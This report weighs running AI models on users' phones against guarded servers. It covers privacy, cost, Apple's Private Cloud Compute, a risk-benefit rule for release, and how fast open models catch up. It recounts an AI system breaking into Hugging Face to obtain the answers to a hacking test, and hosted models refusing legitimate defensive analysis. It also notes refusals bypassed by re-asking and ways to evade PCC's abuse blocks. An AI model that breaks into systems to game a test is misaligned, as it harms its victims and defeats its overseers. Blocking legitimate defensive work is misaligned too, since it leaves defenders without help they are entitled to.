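Keeping weights in a few guarded sites may make them easier to protect, but it puts users' data at greater risk. When a service handles everyone's requests in a few places, thieves, governments and dishonest employees have only a few places to look. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of its privacy-protecting servers, says that data kept only on users' devices has no central point of attack. Someone who wanted a million people's requests would have to get into a million phones or find a flaw that they all share.

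### Privacy

When a model runs on a phone, the request, the documents it draws on and the answer can all stay there, leaving the developer with no log of them. Users of an ordinary hosted service have to trust the provider's promise not to keep logs. Apple points out that outside researchers generally can't verify such a promise, and that a software update could start logging by accident.

*Less Is More* (2026), a paper about building small language models into a phone app, calls the privacy of on-device inference "an architectural fact". That claim is too strong, because an app that runs a model locally can still upload the request or the answer. A phone may also send some requests to a server without notifying its owner.

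Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) checked which of Apple's AI features run on the device in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. On a Mac, proofreading and rewriting used the local model, but summarising text or turning it into a list used Apple's servers. The system switched between them without telling the user and had no setting for using only local models. Dittmar and colleagues also write that turning on Apple's AI features sends all of a user's emails to the servers, but their table lists automatic email previews as running on the device.

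### Working without a connection

A hosted model is unavailable whenever the user's connection or the service fails. If each works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the user is without the model for about 87 hours a year. A copy on the device avoids both failures, although the device needs a charged battery.

Offline use suits tasks that need only what is already on the device, such as translating a menu, transcribing a recording or drafting a reply. An offline model can't look up today's news.

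### Speed

A request to a server has to cross a network and may wait in a queue. Running the model on a phone avoids both delays, but the phone takes longer to process the prompt. *DiSCo* (2025) measured both effects, using four commercial services for the server side. The wait for the first token was unpredictable on servers and barely depended on the prompt's length, while on devices it was predictable and grew in proportion to that length.

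A device can start answering short prompts sooner than a server can. Suppose that a server takes half a second to start answering and a phone processes 300 prompt tokens per second. The phone starts first if the prompt is under 150 tokens, but it needs 10 seconds to process a 3,000-token document.

Measurements vary widely:

- In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 0.37–0.47 seconds per request. One with 2 billion took up to 3.18 seconds.
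- *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) reports 7.5–8.0 seconds before a device model's first visible response, compared with 2.5–3.0 seconds for a cloud model. The paper doesn't identify the test device, and network conditions may have affected the cloud figure.
- *P/D-Device* (2025) puts the wait for the first token at several seconds or more on a device and hundreds of milliseconds in the cloud.

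*P/D-Device* proposes that the server supply the first tokens while the device is still processing the prompt. This would shorten the wait, but the prompt would have to leave the device.

Local models can finish longer jobs faster than cloud models, even when they are no faster on single prompts. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on multi-step tasks such as research and scheduling. Their local set-ups finished about four times faster than cloud models, but the best set-up used a model far too large for a phone.

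### Cost

A developer that hosts a model pays for computing power each time someone uses it. When the model runs on a phone, the user supplies the processor and the electricity. *Less Is More* lists April 2026 prices of $0.75–$5 per million input tokens and $4.50–$30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's main models, compared with no charge per request on a device.

Suppose an app has 1 million users who each make 10 requests a day, with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per request. At the lowest of those prices, the developer would pay $12,750 a day, or about $4.7 million a year. Moving to phones would save less than that, because hosting a model small enough to run on a phone would cost much less than using OpenAI's main models. Users would also lose some battery life and storage, and might need a more expensive phone.

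The best local model in *OpenJarvis* averaged 80.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It cost about one eight-hundredth as much in fees, not counting hardware and electricity. The local model has 122 billion parameters, which would take up 61 GB at 4 bits each.

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues put a 9-billion-parameter model into assistants built for Claude, scores fell by 25–39 percentage points. Adapting the prompts, tools and other software to the smaller model recovered 77% of the loss on one benchmark and 57% on another.

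#### How many requests a local model can handle

These benefits apply only to requests that a local model can answer well. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. In open-ended chat, a local model's answer counted as a success if another AI model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's.

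The best local model of 2025 succeeded on 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best of 2023. But the 2025 model has about 120 billion parameters and needs a powerful desktop computer. A model with 4 billion parameters, about the limit for most flagship phones, averaged 49.6% across the four sets of questions.

The study also simulated a system handling 80.2 million requests in a day, sending easier ones to small models on Apple desktops and the rest to a large model on a server. When the system chose correctly 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model.

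Most of this saving came from using smaller models, not from running them locally. Running the same model, one of Nvidia's server chips achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's desktop chip. A company could therefore get much of the saving by hosting small models in its own data centres.

### Who controls access

If only a few sites hold the most capable models, the companies that run those sites decide who may use the models, for what purpose and at what price. Governments can order those companies to cut off a person, a profession or a whole country. One outage or successful attack could leave everyone without service. A copy that the user fully controls would keep working in all these cases.

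NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, says one benefit of open weights is that they reduce a few large developers' control of the AI market. Mark Zuckerberg used a similar argument in 2024 to defend Meta's open models, although Meta had less to lose than its rivals because its business did not depend on selling access to models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write in *OpenJarvis* that individuals who use cloud assistants heavily spend thousands of dollars a year without getting ownership, offline access or stable prices.

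The usual reply is that society can provide wide access without distributing the weights. Competing companies can host models in different countries, each with backup sites. Laws or contracts can guarantee service and give banned users a right of appeal. Governments can pay for access for universities and small businesses.

Apple lets developers whose apps have fewer than 2 million downloads use its larger server model without paying for tokens (Apple, 2026). These developers get a capable model without holding its weights. But Apple sets the download threshold and each user's daily limit, and it could change either.

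The reply is therefore a better answer to unequal access than to dependence. Competition and law can make a company less likely to cut someone off, but only a copy under the user's control makes that impossible. A company also can't cut off a criminal who has a copy, which is the main drawback of this independence.

In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A ban could stop companies from publishing or using such models, but it would not erase the copies people already had.

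### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had an urgent job that hosted models wouldn't do. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had broken into the company. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

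The company wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried leading hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The security team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

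Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* later attributed the break-in to OpenAI's models, which were trying to get the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. An open model had therefore helped the defenders respond to an attack by closed ones.

The incident is good evidence that a company should have a capable model it can run itself. Boudier (2026) gives companies this advice in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide published four days after the disclosure. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which benefits when more people use open models, but the refusals were a real problem for its own staff.

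The incident is much weaker evidence for the benefits of storing models on phones. GLM 5.2 ran on company servers, and a model small enough for a phone might not have been able to do the analysis. A locked phone model could also have refused, as the hosted models did.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. This would prevent the refusals, but the victim of an attack would still have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to another company.

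### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to give users much of the privacy of a device copy while keeping the weights in data centres. It handles requests too demanding for the model on the phone. Google has a similar service, which the security company NCC Group assessed for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025).

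#### How it hides requests

A PCC request goes through five steps:

1. The phone shows Apple's identity service that it is allowed to use PCC. The service gives it a long-lived token, signed in a way that prevents anyone from later linking the token to the user.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does so through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
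3. The phone checks signed reports from a group of servers to confirm that they run software Apple has listed publicly.
4. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Apple's staff can't log in to these servers remotely, and only a fixed set of logs and measurements can leave them. Requests don't reveal who sent them, so an attacker who takes over one server can't use it to target a particular person.

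In 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia chips with the kinds of protection that the TEE.fail researchers had defeated. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra safeguards. A permanent public-style record lists all the Google hardware in the service, which should make it harder to pass off an outside machine as a real server. The signed reports for the most sensitive components depend on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

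#### How far outsiders can check it

Apple says researchers have independently verified its privacy promises. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, but they also found flaws. Some one-time tokens worked two to five times, and the servers didn't check the signature on the long-lived token. An extra value stored with the tokens could also reveal which requests came from the same long-lived token. Apple limits this risk by sending all the information needed to link requests only to the server that handles the request.

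None of these flaws exposed the content of anyone's requests. But Apple has published only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the software to confirm that it matches the source. Trail of Bits, a security company, praised the design in *PCC* (2024) but noted that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the servers' signed reports. Its review relied on Apple's announcement because the code was not yet available. PCC users still have to trust Apple, though much less than they would have to trust an ordinary hosted service.

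#### What it keeps and what it loses

The table uses the comparison that Apple gave app developers in 2026.

| | Model on the device | Model on PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Not needed | Needed |
| Number of requests | No limit | Daily limit for each user |
| Text it can handle at once | 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices | 32,768 tokens |
| Reasoning before it answers | No | Yes |

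Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) keeps most of the privacy of running a model on the device and gives users a more capable model. It also saves app developers money, but only because Apple pays for the servers. Users can't use the model offline, and they still need Apple's permission to use it. The weights get the advantages of storage at guarded sites.

#### What happens to misuse monitoring

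PCC lacks much of the monitoring that ordinary hosted services use to catch misuse. Filters could still check requests and answers inside the servers, but Apple keeps no record of the requests, so its staff can't investigate a suspicious user.

Apple can still limit how much anyone uses the service. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A second check sometimes disabled a token for one to two months, in one case after only 400 consecutive requests a day. These limits, like a phone's slow speed, would hinder only large-scale misuse.

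The design also lets Apple block a token linked to abuse without learning who owns it. Apple had not yet used this feature when Dittmar and colleagues ran their tests. They warn that the unchecked signatures could let attackers get around such blocks, and they obtained six long-lived tokens from a single device before reaching Apple's limit.

Until 2026, the risk was small because PCC served narrow features such as summarising text, and Apple offered no general chatbot on it. Other companies' apps can now send it their own prompts, so people can ask it for many more things. The limited logs may also make ordinary faults harder to find. Trail of Bits warned that Apple's engineers might not notice if users' requests drifted away from the training data and the model's answers got worse.

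### Locked copies and open weights

Some benefits come from having the model on the device, while others require open weights. A locked copy, which is a copy of closed weights stored on a device, provides only the first kind.

| Benefit | Locked device copy | Open weights on the user's machine | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests stay on the user's machine | Yes, if the software keeps them there | Yes, if the software keeps them there | No |
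| Works offline | Yes | Yes | No |
| No charge per request | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a daily limit |
| Works without the company's permission | Only until an update or an expired key removes it | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can inspect the weights | No, unless they extract them | Yes | No |
| Users can modify the model | No | Yes | No |

Inspection lets outsiders check a company's claims about its model. To run standard exams on Apple's server model, Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off security features on a Mac and collect tokens from several devices. When they used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 tests, the model scored lower on one exam than Apple had reported. They could not tell whether the model, its settings or the version of the exam explained the difference. With open weights, they could have downloaded the model and found out at least whether it or its settings were responsible.

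With weights they can modify, a hospital can train a model on its own terminology, and a small language community can improve a model that handles its language badly. Someone can also train away the model's refusals. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Apple's and Google's on-device systems tie the model to the company's own software and provide no way to learn from how a person uses them.

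Locked copies also do little to reduce the power of large companies. The phone's manufacturer still decides which devices get the model, what it refuses to do and when to replace it. A company that puts closed weights on phones can fairly claim to offer privacy and offline use, but not independence. People who want to inspect or change the model in Google's newest phones are better off with Gemma 4, the open model Google built it on.

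## How to decide which models may go onto devices

Privacy and offline use are worth having with almost any model, but the harm from a leak depends heavily on what the model can do. Leaking a summariser would be a nuisance at most, but leaking a model that could help a novice build a weapon might be disastrous. A developer therefore has to decide for each model whether to allow it on devices, and roughly comparing the benefits and risks can help.

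### A decision rule

The developer should put a model on devices only if:

added benefit > added chance of a leak × harm if leaked × share of that harm not already possible with open models

- The added benefit is what people gain from device copies compared with the best alternative, such as running the same model on privacy-protecting servers. It is a net figure, because people can misuse a locked copy offline without extracting anything, and the developer has to subtract that harm.
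- The added chance of a leak is the chance with device copies minus the chance with guarded sites alone. A "leak" here includes theft and extraction. For phones, this chance depends more on flaws that all the devices share than on how many there are.
- The harm if leaked is the average harm people would do with usable weights after training away the model's refusals. It covers the whole time the model stays useful, since the developer can't recall it.
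- The share not already possible runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if an open model already allows the same harm, and 1 if no open model helps at all.

The benefit and the harm have to be measured in the same unit. Dollars are convenient, although people disagree about how to put a price on deaths.

Both of the following examples are invented, including every number in them.

| | Small summariser | Model with a rare, dangerous ability |
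|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Summarise messages, as many open models can | Give untrained people effective help with biological weapons |
| Added benefit in a year | $50 million | $500 million |
| Added chance of a leak in a year | 30% | 5% |
| Harm if leaked | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Share not already possible | 2% | 90% |
| Expected added harm | $120,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Where to put it | Devices | Guarded sites |

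The summariser's benefit is more than 400 times its expected added harm. Even if a leak were certain, the added harm would be only $400,000, so the decision doesn't depend on how well the phone protects the weights.

For the dangerous model, the expected added harm is nine times the benefit, even though better protection makes a leak much less likely. To break even, the developer would have to reduce the added chance of a leak to below about 0.56% a year. Nobody has shown that a phone can protect weights that well from its owner.

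### What an open equivalent changes

The added-harm argument is that a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, as with Gemini Nano 4 and Gemma 4.

The risk that a phone model adds depends on what the most capable open model of any size can already do, because a criminal can rent a server to run it. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Few phone models could do anything harmful that a model of that size could not. The main exception would be a small specialist model that a company had trained on rare, dangerous data.

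The open model also has to be as capable at the dangerous task, and general test scores can be misleading about this. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release, but still found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The rule leaves out the developer's commercial loss, which an open equivalent does not reduce. Suppose a leak of the summariser would cost its developer $200 million in sales. At a 30% chance of a leak, the expected loss would be $60 million, more than the added benefit. The developer might then keep the model off phones, or spend heavily on encrypting it, even though a leak would do the public almost no harm. Governments have less reason to care about lost sales than about weapons.

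Each release also adds to what the next developer can treat as already possible. Suppose that every new open model allows 10% more harm than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after eight releases the possible harm has more than doubled. A leaked model has the same effect. One remedy is to also compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, to show the total increase since then.

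### How long open models take to catch up

Putting a model on devices adds less risk of harm once an open model has the same ability, because people could already misuse the open model. Several groups have measured how long open models usually take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied models small enough to run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. It calculated that the card's 32 GB of memory can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models that fit on the card and another to those of the best models overall, and measured the average time between them.

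The lag was 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the test. It was longest on LM Arena, where people compare answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025. A gaming card also has several times as much memory as a phone can give a model.

The 2026 estimates cover open models of any size:

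| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models | Date of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January–May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | Models released up to June 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the period and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To get the four-month figure, it counted the open model as a match when the scores were too close to separate. Requiring the open model to score higher gives six months.

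Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers do not always release their best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the lag at 93 days, the time since a Claude model reached the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. Any single figure therefore depends on the date of measurement.

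The 2026 figures allow only a rough update of the gaming-card estimate. According to Epoch AI, open models of any size lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so fitting a model onto one gaming card seems to have added another three to nine months. If it still does, general abilities at the frontier would now reach a gaming computer after about 7 to 13 months, and a phone later.

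#### Hacking abilities

Open models may lag behind closed ones by a different amount on a dangerous ability than they do in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

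AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. AISI gives less weight to the network test because it has few such networks, and they lack active defenders. Two closed models also made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

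### How abilities fit into less memory

Distillation and quantisation bring a large model's abilities to small devices. In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to improve an 8-billion-parameter model, training it on outputs from its much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, the small model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of difficult science questions, and 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60% and 74% about eight months earlier. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, the distilled model takes up 4.4 GB.

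Quantisation can shrink a model much further. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, that stores each weight as either +1 or −1. Small groups of weights share a scaling factor, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per weight. This shrinks the model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, and it runs on an iPhone 17 Pro.

| Kind of task | Original score | Score at 1.125 bits per weight |
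|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 91.7 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Using tools and working in steps | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 59.6 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 76.1 |

The compressed model kept about 90% of the original's overall score, but the losses were uneven. Its tool use score fell by 14 points and its mathematics score by less than 4. A developer can't assume that a dangerous ability shrinks in line with the overall score, so it should test the compressed model it plans to ship.

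#### Where memory still binds

PrismML says that a 12 GB iPhone makes only about 6 GB available to the model. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* tests models of up to 8 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, but some of these are still too large or too slow for a phone.

The weights also have to share this memory with a cache, which stores the results of processing the conversation so far and grows as the text gets longer. Bonsai leaves about 2 GB for the cache and everything else. For the larger models on a gaming card, Epoch AI assumes that the cache needs 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens and would need about 15 GiB for 20,000 (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB).

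A device's memory limits long tasks more than short ones. A phone model may answer a single chemistry question well but be unable to keep track of a network attack with dozens of steps. Engineers can ease this limit by compressing the cache or, as Apple does with its largest device model, leaving idle weights in flash storage. Developers should expect this limit to loosen, so they should not treat it as a safeguard.

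### Falling costs

The price of using a model with a given level of ability is falling even faster than the memory such a model needs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

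The price falls fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. They also warn that tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

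Cheaper AI affects both sides of the decision rule. If computing costs fell 13-fold each year, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two, so more people could afford to misuse either a leaked model or an open one. According to AISI, a full run of the simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it was catching up with, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

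Falling prices for hosted models also shrink the benefit of device copies. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, an app that spends $4.7 million a year on a hosted model would spend about $360,000 the next year for the same quality. Saving money would then be a much weaker reason to move the model onto phones, though the privacy and offline benefits would be unchanged.

### How the answer changes with time

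The 90% in the dangerous example assumes that open models won't match the leaked model's ability for most of its useful life. Suppose the model leaks on the first day of a three-year useful life, and the $100 billion of harm would be spread evenly over those years. If an open equivalent arrives after L months, the share of the harm that open models wouldn't already make possible is L ÷ 36.

| Lag before an open equivalent | Share not already possible | Expected added harm |
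|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | $417 million |
| 4 months | 11% | $556 million |
| 7 months | 19% | $972 million |
| 12 months | 33% | $1.7 billion |

With an added benefit of $500 million, the answer changes at a lag of 3.6 months, which is between Raschka's figure for December and Epoch AI's average for early 2026. The decision could therefore depend on which estimate is used. Neither figure is reliable for a rare ability, because open developers might filter out the relevant data or decide not to publish, and the ability might then stay rare for years.

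The developer can also wait. If it kept the model at guarded sites for four months, users would lose a third of the year's added benefit, or $167 million, which is much less than the $556 million of expected harm from shipping immediately. When an open equivalent appeared, the developer could compare the two models again and perhaps ship its own, since the public would already face the danger from the open one.

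### What a safety framework implies for devices

Some developers publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the protection it needs. Anthropic's is the clearest example of this for weight security. An earlier version set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. A separate threshold covered the ability to automate AI research.

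Anthropic's policy covered storing a model as well as offering it to customers. The company could "deploy or store" a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment confirmed that it didn't need stronger ones. A copy on a phone is a stored copy, so presumably a model above the threshold could not go onto phones. RAND rules out local devices from SL2 upwards, and ASL-3 is roughly equivalent to SL3.

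This is an inference, not a rule Anthropic wrote about devices. Anthropic describes its current policy as voluntary and has revised the text several times in 2026.

A framework would need only a few additions to cover devices directly. The developer would train the refusals out of the exact version it planned to ship before testing it, since a thief could do the same. It would compare the results with those of the best open models on the same dangerous tasks, and repeat the comparison before each major update. Refusals should count for little as a safeguard. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of the hacking tasks, AISI got around this by asking a few more times.

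### Where the law draws the line

A locked copy of a model on a phone is legally closed, but the user physically holds it, so rules that distinguish only between open and closed models fit it badly.

A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed frontier models for hacking risk. It does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A locked phone model is closed, but it is unlikely to be a frontier model, so the framework would probably not cover it either.

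The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats open models differently. It exempts their developers from some documentation duties if the weights are public and the licence permits use, modification and sharing. Closed weights on a phone don't qualify, even if a skilled owner could extract them. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also provide adequate cybersecurity.

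The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each training token, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^23, about a fiftieth of the threshold. Most phone models would therefore escape the security duty because they are small, wherever their copies are stored. Exempting a summariser is sensible, but a small specialist model with a dangerous ability could also fall below the threshold.

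### Objections to the rule

No one has measured how often device copies leak, and estimates of the harm from a leaked model could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The developer can still work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. For the summariser, the harm would have to be more than 400 times larger than estimated, so a rough guess is good enough. The decision about the dangerous model would change if the harm were nine times smaller than estimated, which is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

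In such cases, the average harm is the right figure to use, rather than the most likely outcome, because the risk falls mostly on other people. Suppose the $100 billion is the average of a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 90% chance of no harm. A developer that planned for the most likely outcome would put the model on phones, while one that used the average would not.

Another difficulty is that shipping a model too early is a worse mistake than holding it back too long, because a developer can ship a withheld model later but can't recover an extracted copy. Under the bare rule, a developer would go ahead if the benefit were $501 million and the expected harm $500 million. Requiring a margin, perhaps tenfold, would be wiser when the developer has had little time to study what the model can do, and the summariser would still pass easily.

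Selling the model on only 1% of phones as a trial might hardly reduce the chance of extraction, because an attacker needs only one phone, and it would provide only about 1% of the benefit. A trial among trusted testers, or on servers, would give the developer time to learn about the model without exposing the weights to anyone who buys a phone.

The hardest objection is that competitors may release what one developer withholds. If five developers each had an 80% chance of keeping an ability off devices for a year, the chance that all five would succeed is only 33%. American restraint alone might achieve even less, since the leading open models are Chinese and, by Raschka's figures, about three months ahead of the best American ones.

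Anthropic acted alone when it recently delayed its next frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and might extend the delay. Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training, which would apply to its competitors. A developer gives up less by keeping a dangerous model off phones than by delaying it, because the developer can still sell access from guarded sites.

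Keeping a model off devices is less valuable if competitors are likely to release the same ability, but it still gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare with the help of the best closed systems. A leak from a phone would end that period early, and would add harm until another developer released the same ability.

People disagree about how much defenders gain from the time before attackers get a better model. In The Next Web's account, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more, which suggests that wide access to strong models helps defenders. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its systems, so the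 hospital may need every month it has before the gang gets a better model.
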